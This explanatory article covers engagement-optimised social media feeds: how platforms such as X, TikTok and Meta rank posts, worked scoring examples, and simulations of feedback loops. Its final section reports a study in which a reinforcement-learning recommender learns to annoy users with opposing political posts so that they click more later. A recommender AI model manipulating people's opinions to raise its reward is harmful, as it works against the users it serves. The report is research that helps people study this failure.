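# Engagement-optimised feeds and the shift from seeking content to waiting for it

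## What does it mean to wait for content instead of looking for it?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a larger collection. YouTube uses one to pick videos, Amazon to pick products and Instagram to pick posts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these systems from search engines by their ability to suggest items without a query. Social media platforms show most recommendations in a feed, a stream that the user scrolls through. In an engagement-optimised feed, the software orders posts or videos mainly by how much engagement it predicts each will produce, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, watches, likes, comments or shares.

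Anyone can use such a feed without searching, following an account or writing anything. People spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok watching a feed of this kind, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case against Meta. Critics often say that these feeds have made people passive, but "passive" can mean several things, and evidence that people are passive in one sense often doesn't show that they are passive in another.

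### Four ways to find a recipe

When someone types "red lentil soup" into a search box, those words limit what can come back. An essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes this its main contrast between search and feeds, since a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, while a search term constrains it fairly tightly.

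She can also look at what a cook she follows has posted lately. If the app lists posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, she has a chronological feed. The same essay calls this the subscription model and compares it to subscribing to a newspaper or a cable channel. She has chosen to follow the cook, who decides what to publish.

Friends can also pass content on. Once users can reshare posts, a stranger's recipe can reach someone through a chain of people who each thought it worth sending. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020) studied people who could get content from both subscriptions and friends on the Chinese app WeChat. It found that how much readers relied on each source depended on how much content it supplied and how good that content was. Older users with less experience of WeChat relied more on friends. Readers who knew what they wanted went straight to whichever source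 usually had it.

The fourth route may begin when she isn't thinking about lentils. She opens TikTok on the bus, its For You page starts playing videos, and the fifth happens to be about dal. The app records how long she stays on it, which is called dwell time or, for video, watch time. Staying, pausing and skipping are implicit signals, which the system treats as preferences even though she hasn't stated any. Following the cook or pressing "Not interested" would be an explicit signal, an action meant to state a preference. If she watches the dal video to the end, more cooking videos arrive. She watches some of those too, partly because they are there, and her viewing trains the next round of recommendations, creating a feedback loop. The system also occasionally shows her a video she may or may not like, such as one on sourdough, to learn how she reacts, which engineers call exploration.

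Searching and choosing a subscription are both content-seeking, which means finding items oneself. Content-awaiting means opening the app and taking what the feed supplies, without searching or choosing a source. Friends' shares fall between the two, because users choose their friends, though presumably not for the content they share, and then take whatever those friends send.

"Content-awaiting" is a descriptive label, and researchers have no agreed scale for it or standard way to count it in usage logs. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) makes the closest distinction, between browsing without a goal while the system decides what comes next and expressing a clear need in a query. It argues that many people are in neither state, because they want their feed to change but cannot say what they want instead. *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (2024)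 found a similar distinction in interviews, between "undirected" and "directed" consumption, and participants moved between the two depending on their goals and situation. Waiting for content is therefore better understood as something people do at certain times than as a trait of certain people.

Seeking and waiting also overlap, because what people search for can affect what the feed shows them later. A participant in *Design Implications for a Social and Collaborative Understanding of online Information Assessment* (2024) expected that repeated recipe searches would fill the feed with other recipes. Following an account can also be a way to influence the feed. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) still followed bloggers when necessary, because the algorithm then favoured their posts, but had no interest in remembering their names. That kind of follow works more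 like a feed setting than a subscription, and a researcher who only counted follows would miss the difference.

### From friend lists to strangers' videos

Recommendation is older than social media. Amazon introduced the first widely known large-scale system online in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both used collaborative filtering, as in "customers who bought this also bought that". Early social networks did not use it, and users determined what appeared by choosing whom to add or follow. Facebook, which opened to Harvard students in 2004, was a tool for adding friends and seeing their posts. Instagram, launched in 2010, showed photos from the accounts a user followed.

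Then the lists grew too long to read. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the posts largely determined which ones they saw. Facebook was already ordering posts in 2010 with a formula called EdgeRank, which engineers tuned by hand to favour recent posts and people the user had interacted with. Machine learning later replaced it. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In all these cases, the software sorted posts that still came mostly from people the user had chosen.

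Around 2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos by click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when shown it, to ranking them by watch time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes the change to misleading thumbnails, which ranking by clicks had rewarded. *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that YouTube was trying at the time to make its advertising business work at scale, and treats the two explanations as compatible.

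TikTok largely dropped the list. Its owner, ByteDance, had been launching products since 2012 that recommended content without a social network, and it brought TikTok to the United States in 2018. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. Meta calls content from accounts the user has friended or followed "connected" and all other content "unconnected". Reels are entirely unconnected. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that by January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. Those shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram over the previous two years.

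Those figures come from Meta's records, and a small share for friends helped Meta argue, successfully, that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for viewers. But a British survey also found a small share for friends. *Revealed* (2026), a press release from the think tank IPPR, reports that 1,000 people sorted the top four posts in the feed they used most. They said 18% came from people they actually knew, 35% were from influencers and public figures or were recommended content, and 29% were from adverts and brands. The 18% is close to Meta's 17% only by coincidence, since Meta's figure is a share of time on one app and IPPR's is a share of posts across five. Still, both suggest that friends no longer fill most of the feed.

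In the summer of 2022, more than 260,000 people signed a petition asking Instagram to show them their friends' posts (Links I Would Gchat You, *Revenge of the lurkers*). The company cut back its recommendations for a while, but the longer trend towards them continued. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described two large sets of content that the apps draw on, one from friends and followed accounts and one from creators the user does not follow. He then announced a third, a "nearly infinite" supply of personalised content that Meta's image and video models will help to make.

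### Three claims that come apart

One could draw three claims about users from this history. The first is that they search and choose less for themselves. The second is that they participate less actively, where active participation means posting, commenting or sharing rather than only viewing. The third is that they have less user control, meaning the ability to change what the feed shows in the way they intend. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

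A person may search for content often and never post. For example, someone might look up every recipe and read ten reviews before buying a saucepan, but never leave a comment. A teenager might instead go weeks without typing a query, watch whatever the For You page plays, and write jokes in the comments on half of it.

Control varies separately from both. One man interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, and the app then filled his feed with material on AI. That could happen to someone who searches every day and posts every week. A person who only scrolls might have a good deal of control if a tap or two on "Not interested" reliably removed what she disliked. Instagram now has a page called "Your Algo" where users can write instructions for their recommendations in ordinary language. Someone who types one sentence there and then scrolls for an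 hour has stated a choice but has still spent the hour waiting for content.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Researchers can study searching and choosing through queries, visits to particular pages and picks from a menu. They can measure participation by counting posts and comments, but counting only public ones is misleading. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Facebook and Instagram users have become far less likely to post publicly and now share mainly through private messages. Testing control requires someone to try to change a feed and an observer to check whether it changed. Asking people whether they feel in control is a poor substitute, because they can misjudge how much control they have. Stray and colleagues cite research finding that placebo controls, buttons that do nothing, can make users more satisfied, and other work finding that users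 may not notice even large effects of working controls.

The nearest thing to a formal measure of control comes from Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*. They define attentional agency as the ability to distribute one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. They write the value of a feed to a user as

$$U(\phi,\theta)=\sum_n \delta_n\,u(\phi_n,\theta)$$

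Here $\phi_n$ is the item in position $n$, $u(\phi_n,\theta)$ is its value to a user with tastes $\theta$, and $\delta_n$ is a discount factor that shrinks further down the feed because people pay less attention there. "Pull" is the value the platform delivers to the user as a fraction of what it could deliver, given its technology and what it knows of her preferences. "Push" is the corresponding fraction for someone who wants her attention, such as an advertiser or an influencer.

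Suppose that only the lentil recipe is worth anything to our cook and that the platform knows this. Under a common form of the discount, the item in third place counts half as much as the item in first, so a feed that puts two adverts above the recipe has a pull of one half. The calculation doesn't depend on whether she searched. A feed that guessed her wishes perfectly would give her full pull even if she only scrolled, so on this measure waiting for content is quite different from lacking agency. The measure's weak spot is $u$, because platforms infer it from behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that what people attend to can diverge sharply from what is good for them, giving addiction as one example.

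Four older research concepts each describe part of what it means to wait for content. Lurking means reading an online community without posting in it, so it only describes participation. Passive use, which researchers usually pair with active use, is broader and less precise. *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior* (Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2025) uses such a pair to study how awareness of algorithms relates to what people do on social media. People who believe that "news will find me" think they don't need to follow the news because it will reach them through friends and feeds, but they can still search a great deal. Sense of agency is a psychological term for the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens, so it concerns how much control people feel they have. None of the four measures how often someone opens an app and accepts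 whatever it shows them.

### Quiet audiences before ranked feeds

Lurking goes back at least to Usenet and the bulletin boards, long before any platform ranked a feed by engagement. Regulars there tended to regard lurkers as creeps or free-riders. Links I Would Gchat You credits the researcher Jakob Nielsen with the rule of thumb that 1% of a community's members write most of the content, 9% contribute now and then, and 90% only read. The proportions vary a lot between communities. On Twitter, a quarter of users produced 97% of the posts. On TikTok, where the algorithm matters most, about half the users in a 2018 survey said they had posted their own videos. That figure is self-reported and dates from the app's early days, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that a stronger algorithm must lead fewer users to post.

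Television viewers in 1975 interacted even less, since they picked a channel, watched whatever was on and had hardly any way to respond, yet no software ranked programmes for them. So the finding that most people on a video app only watch does not show that ranking is the cause. Showing that would require changing the ranking for some users, leaving it alone for similar ones, and finding that the two groups then behaved differently.

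Platforms can now make use of viewers who only watch. Older social networks needed people to post, follow and like, and their designers added features such as the "like" button to encourage this. TikTok shows videos to people who have not even opened an account, and its system can learn from watch time alone. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a person who watches for an hour a day over four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

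## How does a feed turn clicks, watch time and shares into a ranking?

A record of half a million reactions is valuable to a platform mainly because it helps predict the next one. Most feeds rank items by such predictions, and the steps are similar across companies. The software gathers candidate items, predicts how the user would react to each, combines the predictions for each item into a score, adjusts the order and then records what the user does.

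X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how a feed ranks posts because it has published parts of its code several times since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the September 2025 version, starting at the finished feed and tracing each decision back through the code. Companies rarely write about the more practical side of the work. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (Wang, 2023) is an engineer's account of it for other engineers, though most of it rests on industry experience that readers cannot check.

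### Gathering candidates and predicting reactions

When our cook opens her feed, the platform may have billions of posts to choose from. Scoring them all would take too long, so it first discards nearly all of them using fast methods. According to Wang, a large system runs more than 20 retrieval models for this, gives each a quota, and might pass 5,000 items to the next stage.

One common kind, the two-tower model, uses one neural network to turn what the platform knows about her into a list of numbers, and another to do the same for each post. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, and the system fetches the posts closest to her. Other models start from something she has already reacted to, such as the dal video, and fetch other posts that people who reacted to it also reacted to. On X in 2025, this stage produced about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user followed and the rest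 from around 35 sources of posts by strangers.

Many systems then make a rough first ranking. Wang's rule of thumb is that this step handles ten times as many items as the main ranking model and uses a tenth as much computation on each.

The main model predicts several things about each remaining post. X's 2025 code makes 15 predictions per post, including how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reduces the logic to one question: how did users like this one engage with posts like this one? The model bases its predictions mostly on past behaviour, particularly the items a person has interacted with most recently. It can learn from this behaviour that people who cook lentils often cook chickpeas too, so no engineer has to enter that fact.

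Individual predictions are often wrong. According to the same essay, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built a tool to analyse the content of TikTok videos and used it to predict something easier, whether a person would watch more than a tenth of a given video. It was right 70% of the time. Feeds can work despite these errors because users can easily swipe past a bad recommendation, and because small gains in accuracy add up over millions of people.

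### Combining the predictions into a score

At this point the system has a set of probabilities for each post, but it needs a single order. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the post, and $k$ is a type of reaction, such as a like or a reply. $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user will react in that way if the feed shows her the post. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that reaction counts. The feed places posts with a higher score $S$ nearer the top. A weight can be negative, so a post's score falls if the model predicts that she may report it. The formula does not include the number of likes a post already has, although the model may use such counts in its predictions.

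Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, used the same basic form, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which pieced the formula together partly from leaked documents. Facebook then adjusted the sum for how close the user was to the person posting.

Twitter published a set of weights in 2023 and soon replaced it. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the replacements as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Bekavac and Mayer cite the same ratio of 27 to 1 between a reply and a like. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* says a reply is worth 27 retweets, twice the replacement figure, which probably comes from the earlier file. X has since changed the weights, but these show how the sum works.

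Suppose the model gives our cook a 5% chance of liking post A and a 3% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 20% and 0.2%. Then

$$S_A = 0.5\times 0.05 + 13.5\times 0.03 = 0.43$$

$$S_B = 0.5\times 0.20 + 13.5\times 0.002 = 0.127$$

Post A scores much higher than Post B, although she is four times as likely to like B. Nearly all of A's score comes from the reply term, and her predicted chance of replying is only 3%.

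If the model also predicts that she will spend 6 seconds on A and 20 seconds on B, a feed that ranks posts by predicted viewing time would put B first. Only the ranking signal has changed, not the posts or the user's tastes.

Post A might be a complaint that real dal contains no garlic, and post B a calm video of someone making dal. In the 2023 calculation, the chance that someone will watch B to the end without touching the screen adds nothing to its score. If the feed ranks by viewing time, that viewer counts as much as one who comments. A company's choice of signal therefore partly determines whether its feed depends on people responding.

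Companies usually choose weights by trying changes on some users and looking at the results, rather than by deciding in the abstract what a reply is worth. Wang writes that the most important results are the number of active users and how often they return. LT7, a common measure of how often users return, counts how many days out of seven a user opens the app. If LT7 rises and the number of daily users doesn't fall, companies will tolerate a fall in any other metric.

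Platforms that depend on users for content also track engagement rates and the share of daily users who publish something. Still, a person who opens the app every day and never posts or likes anything counts as active on seven days out of seven. A company might give replies a large weight because they bring people back, and reduce that weight if silent viewing turned out to work better.

### Adjusting the order and learning from the response

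Ranking by score alone could fill a user's screen with posts from one prolific cook she likes, so the software spreads similar items out. Wang describes a rule that keeps items from the same category at least five places apart, and methods that weigh an item's score against its similarity to the others. A system may also reserve 2% of what it shows for exploration, choosing from a pool of items considered good for people of the user's age and sex.

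X's 2025 code contains further multipliers. By default, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score, as does a reply, so a reply from an account the user doesn't follow keeps about 56%. Filters remove posts more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen. The software then inserts adverts and suggested accounts among the remaining posts.

As a user scrolls, the app logs what it showed her and what she did. Wang recommends updating the models at least once a day. At midnight, for example, the system can turn the past 24 hours of activity into training examples and continue training the previous day's model on them. Some companies update far more often, which helps the feed keep up with new videos and changing interests but takes more computing power and slows experiments. The log is an imperfect record of taste, since people pay more attention to whatever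 is near the top. Wang reports that many colleagues tried to correct for this and none succeeded.

Masood and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations did not reflect actions the user had just performed. They used browsing sessions by 68 people and donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. Their participants browsed on desktop computers in ten-minute sessions, which may not capture everything that happens on a phone. Many users believe that a like or a share changes the feed at once, but the result suggests that people who "train" their feeds often see a connection between one action and the next few videos that isn't there.

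### From clicks to watch time

When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, it began judging a recommendation by how many minutes the user watched. A video that she ignores counts as zero minutes, and one that she abandons after a minute counts as one. A video's expected watch time is roughly the chance that she will click on it multiplied by the time she will watch if she does.

Suppose 10% of people click on a video with a misleading thumbnail and leave after 20 seconds, while 4% click on an honestly labelled one and stay for five minutes. The misleading video ranks higher by clicks, but the honest one ranks higher by expected watch time, with 12 seconds per showing compared with 2.

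As *Agentic AI* points out, a longer session also leaves room for more adverts. Click-through rate doesn't capture this because it measures one video at a time. Recorded behaviour was also more practical than ratings, because there was much more of it and engineers didn't have to work out what a given person meant by three stars. In 2016 YouTube's engineers described two neural networks trained on what people watched, one to find candidate videos and one to rank them. However, people can watch for a long time and later regret it.

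But a video on YouTube's home page still needed a click before it could earn any watch time. When a user clicks on one of twelve thumbnails, the system learns something about that video but little about the other eleven, which she may not have noticed. Wang calls it a common mistake to train retrieval models on unclicked items as examples of what a user dislikes. Wang thinks they can even serve as examples of what she likes, because the ranking model had already picked them as a good match.

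### Videos that play without a click

Short-video apps removed this step. Kuaishou, one of the largest in China, opens on a feed of recommended videos that play automatically, and the user scrolls down for the next one. Each video fills the screen, so the app can record which one she is looking at and for how long.

In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 248 million videos uploaded to Kuaishou during two weeks in the summer of 2024 with 4.7 million uploaded to Bilibili during the same two weeks. Bilibili is a Chinese platform where people usually choose a video by clicking on it. The median video lasted 18 seconds on Kuaishou and 59 seconds on Bilibili.

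Short videos got more likes and shares per view on Kuaishou than on Bilibili. At a length of ten seconds, 9.3% of Kuaishou views led to a like and 0.67% to a share, compared with 6.7% and roughly 0.34% on Bilibili. For videos of about 1,000 seconds, Bilibili had the higher like rate. Kuaishou led on short videos even though unwanted videos also play there and count as views, which should lower the like rate. Chen and colleagues point out that a click filters out such videos. They also write in their abstract that Kuaishou's users interact less per view, but their own figures contradict this.

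They suggest that Kuaishou is good at guessing what people like, but they didn't test this. The two platforms also differ in their topics and probably in their audiences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the click. It does show that a view means something different when nobody has to choose the video. A view on Bilibili usually starts with a decision to watch, whereas Kuaishou viewers decide whether to stay or leave once the video is already playing.

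This makes skips and pauses valuable, although Chen and colleagues didn't measure them. Someone who watches sixty ten-second videos on Kuaishou in ten minutes would, at the average rates, give five or six likes and probably no shares, but the app would record sixty viewing times. Swiping away after one second is also a fairly clear rejection, which a page of thumbnails seldom provides.

An app can measure viewing time in seconds or as a share of the video's length. Someone who watches one minute of a five-minute video and all of a 15-second clip has spent more time on the longer video, but has watched only 20% of it, compared with 100% of the clip. TikTok's documentation describes watching to the end as a strong signal, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that this may be why very short videos stayed dominant on TikTok after it allowed longer ones. Creators can also respond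 to the measure by making clips that are easy to finish.

### What X, TikTok and Meta have disclosed

X has changed its system substantially since the version that Bekavac and Mayer studied. That code already contained a newer ranking model called Phoenix, but X left it off by default. In January 2026 X published a rewritten codebase, and by May Phoenix was both finding posts by strangers and ranking everything in the feed. xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, says that Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and derives from Grok, the company's language model. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the developers as saying they removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer specify which facts about posts and users they think will matter. The model works from a user's history of interactions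 instead.

X left the weights out of its May release and added them in August. The new codebase is 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Slashdot's repost of a TechCrunch report. Two guides list the weights, and they agree wherever they overlap. One is *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by a marketing agency, and the other is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer went through the code with the help of AI. The table compares some of the new weights with older ones from Landian News and, for the weight on reports, from helloai.

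| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Profile click | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in 2026 is 20, for copying a post's link to share it. Each expected second of viewing adds 0.004. That looks tiny, but it can matter. With the new weights for likes, replies and viewing time, the two posts from before score

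$$S_A = 0.025 + 0.150 + 0.024 = 0.199$$

$$S_B = 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.080 = 0.190$$

The garlic complaint now scores only slightly higher than the calm film. If the model predicted that our cook would watch the film for 23 seconds instead of 20, the film would rank higher. More than two-fifths of its score comes from silent viewing. This example is simplified, because the real system combines about sixty predictions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the scale of the model's predictions also affects how much each weight matters.

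Later adjustments can change the order again. If the user follows the author of post B but not the author of post A, A keeps 75% of its score and falls below B. If she and A's author follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, and A scores far higher than B. A predicted 0.1% chance that she will report A would subtract 0.234, more than A's whole score.

According to a comment in the code, the size of each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. People seldom copy links, so the predicted probability is very small and needs a large weight to have any effect. Dividing 234 by 0.5, as some users did, therefore doesn't show that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight on reports partly reflects their rarity, and the weights apply to what the model predicts a particular viewer will do, not to a tally of what other people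 have done.

The August code starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. The extras replace any posts that later safety checks remove. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25% for later posts. The code can also move one post up to around position 15 if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Phoenix scores each post independently, so X can store the scores and reuse them for three minutes. Someone who refreshes her feed within that time may see mostly the same posts because the system hasn't run a new search.

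TikTok has published less about its ranking but has described some of the models that find candidates. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by two TikTok teams and unrelated to the platform X, describes a model that treats recommendation as predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The sequence consists of the videos a user has interacted with and details such as what she did with each. The model can also take a target action as an input, so that it predicts the next video likely to produce that action.

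X-Rec addresses a limitation of many two-tower models, which represent a person by a single point. If someone likes both lentil recipes and motorcycle repair, her point may land between the two and close to neither. X-Rec learns a distribution of videos she might want next and draws several points from it, so that one can land among the recipes and another among the motorcycles. TikTok uses it as one source of candidates for one type of content. It raised engagement with that type by about 4.1%, but engagement across the app rose by only about 0.01%. The X-Rec report shows the direction TikTok's engineers are taking, but not how the For You page ranks the videos that X-Rec finds.

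Meta has announced a similar plan for large language models (LLMs). Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg saying, on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The statement doesn't specify the models' role, which could be to predict what a user will do next or to describe posts for another model to rank. Grok did the latter in X's 2025 code, attaching 13 pieces of information to each post, such as whether it was spam and how much it resembled "slop".

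### What remains undisclosed

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where the working system depended on something X had left out. The missing parts included the ranking model itself, the instructions X gave Grok and the real values of 30 ranking weights, which all appeared in the code as zero. X also didn't define "slop" or "low quality", so outsiders could see that these labels existed but not why a post was given one. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also expresses doubt that releasing part of the code clarifies much while Grok's role in ranking remains unclear.

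The August 2026 release supplied the missing weights, and X's head of product told TechCrunch that outsiders can now run the ranking model themselves. They still can't confirm that X runs the published code on its own servers, or that the weights haven't changed since the release. TikTok discloses less. Its documentation describes finishing a video as a strong signal but doesn't give its numerical weight. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked.

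Even a full set of weights would leave out the data the models learn from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that this data matters much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of behaviour. To find out why the dal video reached our cook, a researcher would need the cook's history, the trained model and the formula.

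X now lets some users download a file showing whether it has applied any labels to their account or posts. They must have posted at least ten times in the past month, so people who only read cannot get the file.

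## What happens when a ranking system learns from behaviour it has shaped?

Our cook's feed learns from her reactions to posts it chose, and researchers worry about three consequences. The system records no reaction to posts it didn't show her, so some of her tastes may never appear in the data. Seeing the same kind of post repeatedly may change what she likes. And if engineers train the system to maximise long-term engagement, it may score better by making her easier to predict than by serving the tastes she arrived with.

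Most of what researchers know about these loops comes from mathematics and simulated users. One large field experiment, published in 2026, followed such a loop on a real platform, with a result its designers did not intend.

### Tastes that never reach the data

Suppose our cook likes sport exactly as much as cooking and clicks on half of the posts she sees about either. A new system tries ten posts on each subject. By chance she clicks on six of the cooking posts and four of the sport posts. From then on the system shows her only the subject with the higher estimated click rate. After another 100 cooking posts, which bring 50 more clicks, the estimates are

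$$\text{cooking: } \frac{6+50}{10+100}\approx 0.51 \qquad \text{sport: } \frac{4}{10}=0.40$$

The estimate for cooking is now almost right. The estimate for sport will stay wrong because the system never shows her sport again. Of the 60 clicks in her log, 56 (93%) are on cooking. Anyone who read the log as a record of her tastes would conclude that she hardly cares about sport.

An overestimate tends to correct itself because the system keeps testing it, while an underestimate can last indefinitely. If she had happened to click on seven sport posts and six cooking posts, the system would have started with sport, its estimate for sport would have fallen towards 0.5, and it would have switched to cooking once that estimate dropped below 0.6. Exploration helps correct an underestimate, but slowly. If the system reserved 2% of its posts for sport, the next 1,000 posts would include 20 on sport,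 and ten clicks on those would raise the estimate only to 0.47. The platform loses no clicks from the mistake in this example, since she clicks on half of the posts either way, so an engineer watching her click rate would see nothing wrong.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated how a recommendation system that learns from behaviour it has shaped affects a whole community. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean that data on such behaviour mix up what people like with what the system recommended. They created 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user consumed one item. Users had a good idea of what each item was worth to them, but they also favoured items ranked higher. To be chosen over the item in first place, an item in tenth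 place had to appeal to a user more than six times as much. Chaney and colleagues compared four common methods, including recommending whatever is popular, with random recommendations and with an ideal system that ranked items by users' true tastes.

In the simulation, when the methods were trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal system, but the excess later disappeared. When the methods were retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing and users got no extra value. Users who got less value also tended to make choices more like those of their nearest neighbour, perhaps because the models captured unusual tastes badly. In a preliminary test, reweighting the recorded choices to offset past recommendations increased the value users got and reduced the overlap. Users' tastes were fixed, so the feedback loop must have changed their behaviour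 without changing their preferences.

People can become more alike without any of them consuming a narrower range of things. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) measured these two effects separately in another simulation. Each user had a favourite genre, and items differed in genre and in a quality that everyone valued. Recommenders based on past behaviour drew users towards the same popular items but hardly changed the variety that each user consumed. So what happened to our cook can happen to an individual, but it need not be the usual outcome. In the same simulation, recommending the most-consumed items within each genre, instead of overall, made individual users' choices more varied.

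### Tastes that change with exposure

The cook's tastes have stayed fixed so far. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let them move. In their simulations, a user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the chance that she clicks on it is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. After the system shows the item, her interest changes as follows:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\mu_t+\delta & \text{if she clicks}\\ \mu_t-\delta & \text{if she does not}\end{cases}$$

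Someone who starts with a mild liking, an interest of 1, clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises more often than it falls. With $\delta=0.01$, the largest step they used, she will on average click about 83% of the time after 100 showings. Someone who starts with a mild dislike, an interest of −1, goes from clicking 27% of the time to about 17%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. Suppose there is some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. If the system keeps showing the item forever, interest will at some point move further from its starting value than any fixed limit, though it may come back. They also prove that interest goes to one extreme and stays there if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size and strong likes and dislikes keep growing by at least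 some minimum amount on average.

These proofs apply to anyone who meets their conditions, but they don't establish whether real people do. Boredom works in the opposite direction, and a fourth dal video in a row may reduce her interest in cooking. Jiang and colleagues cover that case in a simpler version of the model without randomness, in which interest settles at a stable level if each showing pulls it back towards that level. Real tastes plausibly follow either pattern, depending on the person and the subject. Checking is difficult because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can't observe interest directly. The model also treats items as independent, so growing fonder of cooking has no effect on her interest in sport.

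Their simulations compared how quickly five recommenders moved a user's tastes. Each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Random recommendations moved tastes most slowly. Two standard methods that balance exploration against showing known favourites were faster, and a recommender with exact knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still. The fastest picked the items whose appeal changed most with each showing. Under every method except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five.

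Greater accuracy therefore made the drift worse. Exploration helped only in some cases. Adding a little random noise to the recommender with exact knowledge sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items that took hold faster than the ones it had been showing. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items stopped it for methods that explored, but not for the two with perfect information. Video apps constantly receive new videos, but an "item" in this model can also be a whole category, and new categories are much rarer than new videos.

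### Rewards that favour predictable users

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, most of the recommenders changed tastes as a side effect of showing people what they already liked. With reinforcement learning, changing tastes could itself increase a recommender's reward. This method trains software to maximise the total reward over a series of steps, so the software can learn to accept fewer clicks now to get more later. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

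*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a possible failure called user tampering. Tampering is "learnable" if changing a user's opinions would raise the system's reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Tampering can therefore be learnable even if no system ever exploits it.

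Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The simulation offered 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more attached to their own. Some studies of real social media users support this assumption, though the researchers call their version greatly simplified.

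Under that assumption, tampering could increase the total number of clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing posts would produce 12 clicks on average. But if ten right-wing posts annoyed this user enough to raise the click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, those ten posts would produce one click and the next 20 left-wing posts would produce 15, for a total of 16.

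The trained system found a strategy much like this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, though these got few clicks. It then showed left-wing posts, which now drew stronger reactions. It treated every other type of user similarly, except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic training method that provably reaches the best strategy, so the result shows what works best under their rules. The more complex methods that platforms use might not find it.

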